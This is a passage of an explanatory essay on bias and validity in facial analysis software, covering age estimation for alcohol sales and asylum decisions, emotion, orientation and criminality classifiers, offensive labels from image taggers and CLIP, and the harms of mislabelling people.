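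Developers who find every option objectionable may stop testing for bias, which Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* calls "ethics nihilism". But outside researchers can't use Sony AI's own data to check whether software fails disabled people more often, because it published participants' answers about disability only as totals, to protect their privacy.

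## Estimating age, emotion and character from a face

An age estimate can be checked against the person's date of birth. Psychologists dispute whether any facial movement shows what a person feels, and nobody has shown that a face reveals character, criminality or sexual orientation.

### How software turns a face into an age

An age estimator outputs a number instead of choosing between classes, a task called regression. In a simple design, the network turns a photo into a list of features, *h*, and then calculates

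estimated age = w · h + b

Developers train the network, including the weights *w* and the constant *b*, on photos of people whose ages they know. The usual measure of its accuracy is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of its mistakes in years. If its estimate is 4 years too high for one person, 1 year too low for another and 1 year too high for a third, the MAE is 2 years.

The mean absolute error (MAE) does not show whether age estimates are too high or too low. Software that adds three years to every teenager's age has the same MAE as software that is three years too high for half of them and three too low for the rest, but the first will pass far more children as adults. When a face is ambiguous, a network also tends to give an estimate nearer to the ages that were most common in its training data. If those were mostly adult ages, it will tend to overestimate teenagers' ages.

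### The Challenge 25 buffer

A shop selling alcohol in Britain only needs to know whether a customer is at least 18. Because age estimates are uncertain, the shop can set a "challenge age" of 25. The software then passes anyone it estimates to be 25 or over, and everyone else has to show identification.

A 27-year-old woman buying wine at a self-checkout that uses this rule could be refused a legal sale if the software estimates her age at 23 and she has no ID. If the software's estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with a mean absolute error of 2.5 years, about 26 per cent of 27-year-olds without ID would be refused. A 17-year-old would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing.

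If the software makes one group look two years older than they are, a 17-year-old in that group has a 2.8 per cent chance of passing the age check, more than five times what it would be without this bias. If it makes another group look two years younger, half of the 27-year-olds in that group must show ID. Most of that burden falls on people without documents.

### What NIST finds by sex and region

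*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports NIST's tests on about 11 million official photos. On one set of visa photos, the lowest mean absolute error (MAE) fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. The table shows some results from the August 2025 update. The MAE in the table is for people aged 18 to 24, and the last two columns give the share of 14- to 17-year-olds who would pass a Challenge 25 check with photos taken in immigration offices.

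| | MAE, office photos | MAE, border photos | Boys who pass | Girls who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (002) | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Regula (000) | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Cognitec (000) | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Yoti (003) | 3.3 | 4.3 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Daon (000) | 4.1 | 4.8 | 9.4% | 6.7% |

Of the 33 algorithms in the update, 30 passed a larger share of girls than boys. NIST did not establish why. With Yoti's algorithm, girls were seven times as likely to pass as boys, a gap that would not be visible in a mean absolute error calculated for both sexes together. Raising the challenge age to 28 cut the girls' pass rate from 5.6 to 1.4 per cent, but meant asking more adults for ID.

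The mix of ages in a test also matters. One algorithm estimated that 2 per cent of 14-year-olds were 25 or over, but 29.5 per cent of 20-year-olds, so a vendor who tests mostly on younger teenagers will make the algorithm look more accurate.

Region of birth also affects accuracy. *Asylum by Algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, analysed NIST's April 2026 data on Cognitec's software. Across four sets of photos, the software estimated that more than half of 16-year-olds born in West Africa were over 18, compared with less than a quarter of those born in Eastern Europe.

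Newer algorithms have narrowed some of these gaps. In February 2026, an algorithm from ROC achieved the lowest MAE so far for South Asian women, 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. In NIST's May update, Innovatrics brought its MAE for East African men and women below 3.5 years, and Cognitec reduced its MAE for East African women. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives the lowest Challenge 25 false positive rate as 1.7 per cent, from Dermalog. The article doesn't specify which ages or photos were used to calculate that rate, so it can't be compared with the table. A lower MAE for East Africans doesn't show whether the software still overestimates the ages of West African teenagers.

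### Australia's test near age 16

Australia commissioned a trial of age checks before barring under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* reports how often six face-based products let people through a check for users aged 16 and over.

| True age | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let through | 38% | 59% | 73% | 86% | 91% | 98% |

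The age gate let through nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds and refused 14 per cent of 16-year-olds. Rates across the market may be worse, because the trial left out two providers whose results at this age were consistently poor. The products were overestimating teenagers' ages. Fifteen-year-olds are on average about six months short of 16, so software that erred equally in both directions would have let through fewer than half of them.

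The trial found an MAE of 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin (Fitzpatrick types I and II), 2.60 for types III and IV, and 3.01 for types V and VI. These results met the trial's test of fairness, the four-fifths rule, which American regulators devised to detect discrimination in hiring. As the trial applied it, the rule allows any group's error to be between 0.80 and 1.25 times the average. The ratio for the group with the darkest skin was 1.11.

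That is weak evidence of fairness. The average includes the darkest group's own error, which is 18 per cent larger than the lightest group's. More importantly, the ratio doesn't show whether ages were overestimated or underestimated. The trial's report mentions more false positives among users with darker skin, but it doesn't give pass rates by skin type at each age gate, which a refused 16-year-old or the parents of a 15-year-old would want to know. The trial also tested too few First Nations people to draw a conclusion about them, as the report acknowledges.

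The Guardian later analysed the trial's data and found the software less accurate for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. A 16-year-old who is refused can in principle use another method, and the trial recommends sending anyone near the age limit to one. With a buffer of two or three years, that would include most of the teenagers the check is for.

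### Children at the British border

The UK government wants to use age estimation where a mistake does much more harm. Many young asylum seekers arrive without documents, and immigration officers decide whether to treat them as children. If someone claims to be a child, current policy lets officers treat them as an adult only if two officers independently judge that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" an age significantly over 18. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation*, a guide published in May 2026, proposes giving officers the software's estimate as additional information. The department is testing the technology during 2026 and plans to use it at the border in 2027. It has chosen Cognitec, the company whose matching software had the highest false positive rate for Black women.

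Lighthouse Reports found that Cognitec's age estimation software classified more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as over 18 when given photos from the US border. The photos come from webcams, often in poor light and with the person's head turned, and resemble what officers might take at a port. The journalists obtained an internal Home Office evaluation of seven companies' products. On average, the best product estimated 17-year-olds to be 18 or over. Its error was twice as large for people from Sub-Saharan Africa as for other groups, and it averaged 4.6 years for girls from the region. Sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group whose ages officials questioned in 2025.

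*Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) attributes the two-thirds figure to the leaked evaluation, but it comes from the NIST data. The figure is also for an older algorithm, since Cognitec submitted its current one on 30 April (NIST, *cognitec_001*, 2026). The new algorithm may do better on 16-year-olds, and the Home Office could publish a test of it on that age group before any officer uses it.

The number of children the software would endanger depends heavily on the age threshold. The two-thirds figure counts every estimate over 18. With a threshold of 25, the 2025 version of Cognitec's software would have wrongly classed as adults only about 1 per cent of 14- to 17-year-olds in good photos. The Home Office guide says the software can allow a margin like the one officers apply, but doesn't specify one.

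A wide margin would also make the technology much less useful for catching adults who pose as children, the use the government has promoted. With an MAE of 2.5 years and no bias, only about one 20-year-old in 18 would get an estimate of 25 or more. A narrow margin would catch more of these adults but misclassify more children as adults.

The government's best argument is that officers already make many mistakes. Jha cites an inspection that looked at 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults; local authorities later decided that 22 of them (76 per cent) were children. These were disputed cases, so that is not the officers' overall error rate, but other counts of children mistaken for adults run to hundreds in six months. Software could help as a second opinion if its mistakes differed from the officers', but it will not help a girl who looks older than she is if both judge her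 by how old she looks.

The Home Office says that the tool does not overrule human judgement. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch told Lighthouse Reports that this was little reassurance, because people tend to trust a computer's answer over their own. Jha objects that the estimate would influence a decision that officers usually make before the young person has seen a lawyer, and that carries no right of appeal. A child whom officers class as an adult may have to share a room with unrelated adults and may face detention.

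More than 60 organisations wrote to the border minister in June 2026 to raise concerns (Collings, 2026, *EFF Joins 60+ Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation*). Human Rights Watch calls for the government to scrap the plan in *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026). In October the campaign group Foxglove said in *Email Shabana Mahmood* that the Home Secretary was still refusing to publish the impact assessments. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the department's age assessment committee, suspects that ministers dissolved it just before announcing the plan because its members would have been "quite damning".

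### Does a scowl mean anger?

Emotion software usually sorts faces into a few classes such as happy, sad and angry. It relies on a theory, associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, that each basic emotion has its own expression, which people everywhere make and recognise.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on how reliably people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, and how specific that face is to the emotion. When angry, adults scowled in fewer than about 30 per cent of cases. They also scowl when they are concentrating or confused, or when they have a stomach ache.

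Suppose an office worker is angry 5 per cent of the time, scowls during 30 per cent of that time, and scowls during 10 per cent of the rest because she is reading something difficult. If a camera detected scowls perfectly and labelled each one "angry", 86 per cent of those labels would be wrong. It would also miss 70 per cent of her anger.

Some psychologists are less sceptical. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used software to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries, and found that particular expressions tended to accompany the same kinds of event, such as weddings or fireworks, in different regions. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary. But the researchers measured the events, not what anyone in the videos felt, and an average tendency across millions of clips gives little support for judging what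 one person feels from their face.

A tester can find racial bias without settling this dispute, by checking whether software rates similar expressions differently depending on race. Lauren Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran official portraits of professional basketball players through two commercial services. Face++ rated Black players angrier than white players even when their smile scores were the same. Microsoft's service rated Black players more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but this gap disappeared as the smiles widened. The players may have posed differently in ways that a smile score doesn't capture, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

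More recent models show a similar pattern. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025), models trained on two widely used datasets were more likely to give negative labels, such as anger or sadness, to people who had dark skin or whom annotators had not labelled white, even when they were smiling. Labelling a smiling face "angry" is a mistake under either theory of emotion. The training labels may be one source of the bias. In *Facing Prejudice*, Hugenberg and Bodenhausen (2003) found that white viewers with stronger implicit prejudice saw anger linger longer on Black faces than on white ones.

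### Inaccurate or invalid

A measurement is inaccurate if it is far from the true value, and invalid if it measures something other than what it is labelled as measuring. A bathroom scale that reads 3 kg too high is inaccurate, but its owner can correct for the error. A scale labelled as measuring honesty would be invalid even if its readings were consistent.

Better cameras and more varied training photos can make age estimates more accurate. They can also make scowl detection more accurate and more equal between races, but a scowl doesn't necessarily mean anger, because people also scowl when they concentrate. A company that rejected job applicants labelled "angry" would still reject Black and white applicants who were only concentrating, even if it equalised the rate of that label between the two groups.

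Age estimates have their own validity problem because the software estimates how old a face looks, which may differ from the person's actual age. According to the leaked Home Office evaluation, trauma and hard journeys may age asylum seekers' faces, and this appeared to affect the estimates, though the effect could not be tested systematically. If so, the software could work as trained and still give a 16-year-old the wrong age.

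### Sexual orientation from dating photos

High accuracy doesn't prove validity. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation...*, Wang and Kosinski (2018) used 35,326 photos of white Americans from a dating website, where users had stated whether they were looking for men or women. A face recognition network turned each photo into an embedding, and a simple classifier learned to predict orientation from the embeddings. The classifier could tell which of two men was gay and which was straight 81 per cent of the time, and did the same for women 71 per cent of the time. Human judges were right 61 per cent of the time for men and 54 per cent for women.

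Choosing between two people is much easier than labelling one. If the scores follow bell curves, 81 per cent accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 73 per cent accuracy on individuals. Among 1,000 men of whom 50 are gay, the classifier would then flag about 37 gay men and 254 straight men as gay, so 87 per cent of the men it flagged would be straight.

More contentiously, Wang and Kosinski explained this by arguing that gay people's faces tended to be atypical for their sex, consistent with a theory that hormones before birth influence orientation. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018) offered a simpler explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed in how often they wore makeup, glasses or beards. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, guessing that the one who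 wore eyeshadow was straight, or guessing at random if both or neither did, was right 63 per cent of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions, on topics such as hair length and outdoor work, raised this to 70 per cent, almost the network's score, without any photo. They also pointed out that straight men tend to take selfies from lower down, which makes the jaw look larger.

Wang and Kosinski had acknowledged that their classifier used grooming as well as fixed features. They replied to critics that face shape alone also predicted sexual orientation better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the outline of a face in a selfie depends on the camera angle. They also argued that the threat to gay people's privacy was the same whichever features the classifier used. That is fair for anyone who posts a dating photo, but it doesn't support the theory about hormones.

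John Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) complicates both accounts. On 20,910 new dating photos, a similar network scored 68 per cent for men and 77 per cent for women. Its predictions held up when people changed their makeup, glasses, facial hair or head angle, which counts against the simplest version of the grooming explanation. But a model that saw only heavily blurred photos, with little left except colour and brightness, still scored 63 and 72 per cent, so much of the signal doesn't depend on the shape of facial features. These studies show that dating photos carry information about orientation, but to show that anatomy does, researchers would need photos taken in the same light and pose, without makeup, of people who had no part in choosing the picture.

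### Criminality from police photos

The same flaw is more obvious in claims that faces reveal criminality. Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, reported that a network could separate 730 Chinese men whom police had identified as criminals from 1,126 other men with nearly 90 per cent accuracy. The police had supplied or published the first group's photos, while the second group's came from the internet. As Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) argue in *The "Criminality From Face" Illusion*, a network could score just as well by using expression, lighting or image processing to tell the two sources of photos apart.

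Taking everyone's photo with the same camera would remove that clue, but the label would still be wrong, because police records show whom police suspected or courts convicted, not who committed crimes. If police arrest one ethnic group more often, a classifier trained on their records can score well by recognising that group.

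## How general image models tag and describe people

Many image models that sort photos, search the web or answer questions about pictures label people along with everything else, although they weren't made for faces. A tagger picks labels from a fixed list, a model such as CLIP compares a picture with any phrase a user supplies, and a multimodal model writes its own description. Developers have more difficulty keeping out offensive labels when the wording is less restricted.

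### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

A tagger scores a picture against every label in its vocabulary and attaches the labels that score above a cut-off. In May 2015, Google released a photo app that labelled pictures automatically. Within a couple of months, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that it had labelled photos of him and a Black friend "gorillas", a comparison that racists have made for centuries. Two former Google employees blamed a shortage of Black people in the training photos and said too few staff had tried the feature before launch, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023).

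BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reported that Google apologised and promised to improve its recognition of dark-skinned faces. As an immediate fix, Google deleted the label. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test on 40,000 images in which the app found pandas, baboons and orangutans but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked those words. By 2023 the block seemed to have widened, because The New York Times could not find baboons or orangutans either, though it could still find lemurs. Apple's photo app had much the same gap in its search results.

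Deleting the label stops anyone from receiving it. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported the decision "at least for a while" because people seldom need to find a gorilla and the insult does real harm. The size of the service strengthens this argument. WIRED put the number of users at 500 million. If each had 100 photos of people and the software wrongly applied the label to one photo in a billion, 50 photos would still carry it.

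Outsiders can't tell whether Google ever fixed the underlying fault. When the newspaper's reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a related product, it returned photos of other gorillas without naming the animal. The software could evidently recognise gorillas, but this doesn't show how it would label a photo of a Black person if the word "gorilla" were allowed. A Google home-security camera also mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and Google corrected the error before release. In 2021, Facebook asked people who had watched a video of Black men whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about "Primates" (Michigan Public, 2021).

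A developer can delete only the labels it doesn't need. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* recalls that in 2020 a Google tagger labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun". The word isn't an insult and is useful for tagging other images, so Google had to change how the software classified the picture.

### ImageNet's categories of people

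Some label vocabularies contain many terms that need to be removed. ImageNet, a dataset of 14 million images widely used to train image classifiers, took its categories from the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words. ImageNet's creators ran an image search for each noun and paid online workers to select the pictures that showed it.

Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, reviewed the 2,832 ImageNet categories that describe people. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 of them as unsafe. Some were slurs, while others, such as labels for religion or sexual orientation, could offend if misapplied. Of the remaining 1,239, the researchers judged only 158 to be visual. They questioned, for example, whether anyone could recognise a philanthropist in a photo. A worker asked to pick out photos of philanthropists can only choose people who match her idea of one,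 and a classifier trained on her choices will learn her stereotype.

Yang and colleagues planned to remove the unsafe categories, along with their 600,040 images, and advised developers to train only on the 158 remaining categories that are visual, under 6 per cent of the original number. The students came from a single university department, and the researchers acknowledge that ideas of what is offensive differ and change. They also warn that it may still be wrong to infer a "safe" label from a picture.

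Most classifiers described as trained on ImageNet never learned these labels, because they were trained on a standard subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which are people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The faulty categories mattered mainly to developers who used the full dataset.

### How CLIP compares a face with a phrase

Filtering a model's vocabulary doesn't help when users supply their own labels, as they can with CLIP. OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text. One network turns each picture into an embedding, and another does the same for the text. Training raises the similarity between the embeddings of each picture and its own text and lowers it for mismatched pairs.

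To classify a photo, a user supplies a list of phrases. If *c_k* is the cosine similarity between the photo and phrase *k*, the software gives that phrase the score

p_k = e^(100 c_k) / Σ e^(100 c_j)

where the sum runs over the whole list. The factor of 100 turns tiny differences into confident answers. Suppose a face has a similarity of 0.25 with "a photo of a criminal" and 0.23 with "a photo of a human being", and the list contains nothing else. The software then scores "criminal" at 88 per cent. As with gender classifiers, some label always comes top, even if none of them fits.

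The similarities reflect which words and faces appear together online. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, used CLIP to search for images of a "terrorist" and got mostly pictures of Middle Eastern men. They found the same stereotype in a large dataset that developers use to train such models.

### Non-human and criminal labels

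OpenAI tested CLIP on photos from FairFace, the dataset with seven racial categories. It offered the model 14 labels that combined race and sex, three related to crime and four non-human ones, such as "gorilla". *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) reports that the model chose a non-human label for 4.9 per cent of the photos. The rate was 14.4 per cent for Black people and at most 7.6 per cent for any other group. Adding the label "child" drastically reduced how often the model gave people under 20 a non-human or crime-related label. The error rate in such a test can therefore change greatly with the list of labels, even when the model stays the same.

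In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) examined whether more training data helps. They compared models of the same design trained on either LAION-400M, which contains 400 million pairs of images and text from the web, or LAION-2B, which contains 2 billion. The models labelled portraits of 597 people, all with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt, who had stated their own race and gender. The eight possible labels were "human being", four non-human labels, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows the share of each group that the models labelled "criminal", first with the smaller dataset and then with the larger one.

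| | ViT-B-16 (small) | ViT-B-32 (small) | ViT-L-14 (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Black women | 44% → 33% | 81% → 8% | 21% → 41% |
| White women | 13% → 21% | 9% → 1% | 2% → 23% |

More data mostly reduced "criminal" labels in the small models and increased them in the large one. In the large model, "suspicious person" labels for Black men fell by about as much as "criminal" labels rose, and the share labelled "human being" hardly changed. With the smaller dataset, the model had already labelled most of them as suspicious or criminal. By contrast, the share of white women labelled "human being" fell by 56 percentage points.

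This is weak evidence for any general rule about scale. Only three model designs were available in both versions, and the makers of the larger dataset had also loosened their test of how well a caption fits its picture. Birhane and colleagues say that other labels or another sentence template could easily reverse the result. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) had reported the same rise for Black women, from 21 to 41 per cent, but apparently with the same model and photos, so it isn't separate confirmation. The table does show that ordinary settings can produce appalling labels. In four of its six tests, the software called more than three-quarters of the Black men criminals.

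The non-human labels had almost disappeared from these models. *DataComp* (2023) reported the same for models trained on filtered web data, which gave no group a non-human label more than 0.1 per cent of the time. But those models still labelled 20.7 per cent of the Black men in the FairFace dataset as female.

### Larger datasets or better ones?

Studies of more models suggest that social bias depends on the choice of training data, not only its quantity. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared CLIP with OpenCLIP, a family of openly available models trained in the same way on different data, and concluded that the source of the data was the key factor in social bias. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, which studied 131 CLIP models trained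 on 26 datasets.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models on two tasks with misleading clues. The first task was to classify celebrities as blond or not, and the models tended to fail on blond men because most blond people in the photos are women. The second was to distinguish city cars from country cars shown against the wrong background. The researchers scored each model by its accuracy on the group where it was least accurate. Larger models ranked higher on hair colour, but this advantage disappeared when only model size varied. The size of the training dataset predicted scores more consistently across both tasks.

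Curating the training data also seemed to help. On the car task, models trained on a curated dataset of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7 per cent for the worst-served group, compared with 54.1 per cent for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Other differences between the models may explain some of that gap. Neither task involves labelling people as criminals, so the study is only indirect evidence that curation would reduce the labels that Birhane and colleagues found.

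More data can also teach a model prejudices that it wouldn't learn from a smaller dataset. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, examined 43 CLIP models and found that judgements about a person's sexuality or how trustworthy their face looks emerged only with the largest dataset. This would explain why crude errors can decline with scale while subtler ones appear. A phrase like "looks untrustworthy" is rare in captions, so a model needs a great many captions to learn the pattern.

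### Models that write their own descriptions

Multimodal models now let people query ordinary photo collections in free text. Selier (2024) announced in *Ask Photos* that Google Photos users would be able to ask Gemini, Google's multimodal model, questions instead of searching for labels.

A model that describes images in text converts the picture into a series of embeddings, adds the user's words, and predicts the reply one piece of text at a time. Each prediction depends on the picture and on everything already written. If the reply to "What's happening here?" begins "A woman", the next sentence will probably say "she". An early guess about gender therefore affects the rest of the description, even though the user didn't ask about gender. Developers can't prevent this by deleting a label, because the model needs the words "woman" and "she".

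These models can also compare two faces when asked. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested nine openly available models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers showed each model pairs of faces and asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that both showed the same person. Of the nine, only FaceLLM had special training on faces. The researchers dropped one model because it gave only two different scores.

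The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Random guessing gives 50 per cent. IJB-C is a collection of photos and video frames, and RFW is the benchmark with four racial groups.

| | IJB-C, everyone | IJB-C, African | IJB-C, white | RFW, everyone | RFW, African | RFW, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 29.5% | 35.3% | 27.9% |
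| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9.1% | 34.4% | 39.6% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.4% | 9.2% | 11.1% | 35.0% | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Idefics3-8B | 11.2% | 8.8% | 11.9% | 35.1% | 42.0% | 34.5% |
| Valley2 | 16.2% | 16.0% | 15.3% | 39.7% | 45.9% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.9% | 23.6% | 22.2% | 43.1% | 49.0% | 41.7% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 30.9% | 32.7% | 30.4% | 49.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.7% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 50.4% | 53.3% | 50.2% |

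On IJB-C, white people had the highest error rate of the four ethnic groups with five of the eight models, the reverse of the usual pattern, but on RFW, African people had the highest rate with all eight. The RFW result deserves more weight because IJB-C had only about 670 comparisons between African people, against 5,000 between white people, so FaceLLM's gap of less than a point could easily be chance. On IJB-C, the models could also average their scores over about 20 images per person, which hides many individual mistakes. Women had higher error rates than men with seven of the models on IJB-C, but by at most 3.8 points.

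The table gives each group its own threshold. With one threshold for everybody, the researchers' figures imply that FaceLLM falsely matched about 13 per cent of pairs of photos of different people in the best-served RFW group and about 60 per cent in the worst. Ovis1.5 had the most even rates, but only because its answers were random guesses. Dedicated face-matching systems reach more than 99 per cent accuracy on RFW, so nobody has a good reason to use models like these to check identities. The leading commercial models are far larger, so the benchmark doesn't show how much better they would do.

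### What refusal prevents and what it costs

Developers have also tried to stop their models from answering some questions about people. When OpenAI gave GPT-4 image input in 2023, it trained the model to refuse most requests to name someone from their face or to infer sensitive traits such as race. Refusing to name people prevents harm from correct identifications, such as a stalker learning who a stranger is, as well as from wrong ones.

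Rules about what users can request do not cover inferences that a model can add to a description without being asked. A model may refuse to say what gender somebody is and still write "a man in a blue coat" when a user asks about the coat. To prevent this, a developer also has to set rules for descriptions.

Refusals can also make a product worse for the groups they are meant to protect. In WIRED's test of Google Photos, a search for "African american" returned a picture of grazing antelope, and "black woman" returned black-and-white photos of women. WIRED didn't establish whether Google had deliberately blocked searches by race. Either way, the app sorted people by gender but gave no useful results to a user looking for Black people.

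When an image model refuses to describe a person's appearance, blind users miss information that sighted people can see. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) reports on blind users of Be My AI, an app that describes photos with an OpenAI model. The app mentioned gender, approximate age, hair and sometimes ethnicity, such as "East Asian", and the participants appreciated the detail. But eight participants had encountered inaccurate or insensitive descriptions of people. One said the app had misjudged somebody's gender because it mistook a hidden ponytail for cropped hair. Another said it struggled with a woman who had short hair.

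### What blind users and the people pictured want

Blind users' preferences for image descriptions vary by person and by setting. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) reviews research on alt text, the written description of an image that a screen reader speaks aloud. On social networks, blind and low-vision people wanted to know the gender, race and physical appearance of the people shown. In public spaces, they wanted to recognise acquaintances and learn what strangers looked like. A few also wanted help finding attractive strangers, who might not welcome this.

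Bennett and colleagues (2021) interviewed screen-reader users who were also people of colour, non-binary or trans, and so could speak both as readers of descriptions and as people being described. According to the summary of this line of work in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, blind users considered concrete visual details more appropriate than identity categories. They made an exception for pictures whose meaning depends on race, gender or disability, such as a post in which someone discusses their own.

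*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar limit for descriptions of disabled people. They should stick to what the picture shows, without pity or guesses about a person's abilities, feelings or medical condition. This would allow "a man in a wheelchair by a window" but not "a man confined to a wheelchair, gazing sadly outside".

### Can a description stick to visible features?

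Under this compromise, Be My AI would have correctly described the short-haired woman it struggled with as "a person with short hair." It would still have misdescribed the person with the hidden ponytail, because it got the hair itself wrong, but a mistake about hair is easier to forgive than one about gender.

A description that lists visible details leaves the listener to infer the person's gender. Someone who hears "long hair, stubble and a green dress" may still guess wrong, but they know what the guess is based on and can drop it when they learn more. A listener who hears only "a man" cannot tell how uncertain the label was.

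The compromise works less well for race. Whether skin looks "dark brown" depends partly on the lighting, and even trained annotators often disagree about skin tone. "East Asian" has no good substitute, since describing the person's eyelids would be ruder than naming the category. Software that mentions skin colour only when it is dark treats white people as the default. Developers could check for this by counting how often their model mentions skin colour when describing photos of each group.

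Someone also has to decide which visible features a description should mention. *Auditing Disability Representation* advises against mentioning a disability unless it is visually evident *or* needed to understand the scene, but recommends describing one that is both visible *and* relevant. If a woman with a prosthetic arm is chairing a meeting, the first test allows a description to mention her arm because it is visible, while the second does not recommend it because the arm has nothing to do with the meeting. A sighted colleague would notice the arm at once, and a blind colleague may want to know as much as everyone else in the room.

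When the people pictured have described themselves, the software can use their words. If a caption reads "Six months on testosterone and feeling great", the description can call its author a trans man if he describes himself that way elsewhere in the post. For a stranger in the street, who has no caption, the model could describe the visible details first and guess gender or age only if the user asks, giving its reasons, as in "perhaps a woman in her thirties, going by the hair and clothes". This would give a blind user roughly the same impression a sighted passer-by gets, including the passer-by's mistakes. Some of the people described would still prefer that the software didn't guess.

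## What is wrong with mislabelling a person

People object to wrong labels for different reasons, which one case can illustrate. Suppose a women's gym installs a camera at its turnstile. Software labels each face "female" or "male", and the turnstile opens only for "female". A trans woman with a paid membership walks up, and the software labels her "male".

### She can't get in

An allocative harm is the loss of a good, a service or one's liberty. An outsider can measure such a loss, whether it is as minor as a missed gym session or as serious as the months in jail that followed one wrongful arrest.

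Tickle, the trans woman whom the women's app Giggle accepted and later blocked, won a legal case over such a loss. The company and its founder, Sall Grover, excluded her because of how she looked in a selfie, then refused to readmit her, according to *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), a summary the Federal Court of Australia issued with its appeal ruling in May. The judges found that both acts were direct discrimination and doubled her damages to A$20,000. In September, Australia's High Court blocked a further appeal, as Maskell (2026) reported in *Female-only app Giggle For Girls loses appeal in trans discrimination case*.

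The case depended partly on whom the court compared Tickle with. Giggle proposed a man who wasn't trans. The app would have kept him out too, so by that comparison it had treated Tickle no worse. The judges instead chose a woman who wasn't trans, whom the app would have let in. The *Giggle v Tickle case summary* (2026) by Equality Australia, an LGBTIQ+ rights group that intervened in the case, quotes their reason for rejecting Giggle's comparison, which was that it would "re-enact that discrimination", since it begins by treating Tickle as a man. Software testers make the same choice when they decide how to label a trans person's photo.

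The ruling doesn't settle what every women's service may do, because it interprets one Australian statute and nobody argued that any of the statute's general exemptions applied. Equality Australia notes that UK law now differs significantly.

Counting losses also misses part of the wrong. If a receptionist opens a side door within ten seconds, the woman has lost the same ten seconds as a member whose card jams in the reader, but most people would think something worse had happened to the woman.

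### The turnstile opens and calls her "sir"

Now suppose the gym admits everyone, but a screen greets her with "Welcome, sir". She loses nothing measurable. She is complaining of a representational harm, which means that the software has depicted or classified her in a way that demeans or erases her.

Greeting a trans woman as "male" demeans her, although the word isn't an insult in itself, as "gorilla" is when software applies it to a Black man. People who deny that trans women are women also call them men, so the greeting repeats a claim that others use against her. A short-haired woman who isn't trans might be annoyed by the same greeting, but few people have ever disputed her sex. For a non-binary member, both available greetings are wrong, because the software has no category for non-binary people.

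This explains why identical errors can differ in seriousness, but not yet why misrepresenting someone should matter when she still gets her workout.

### Taylor and Honneth on recognition

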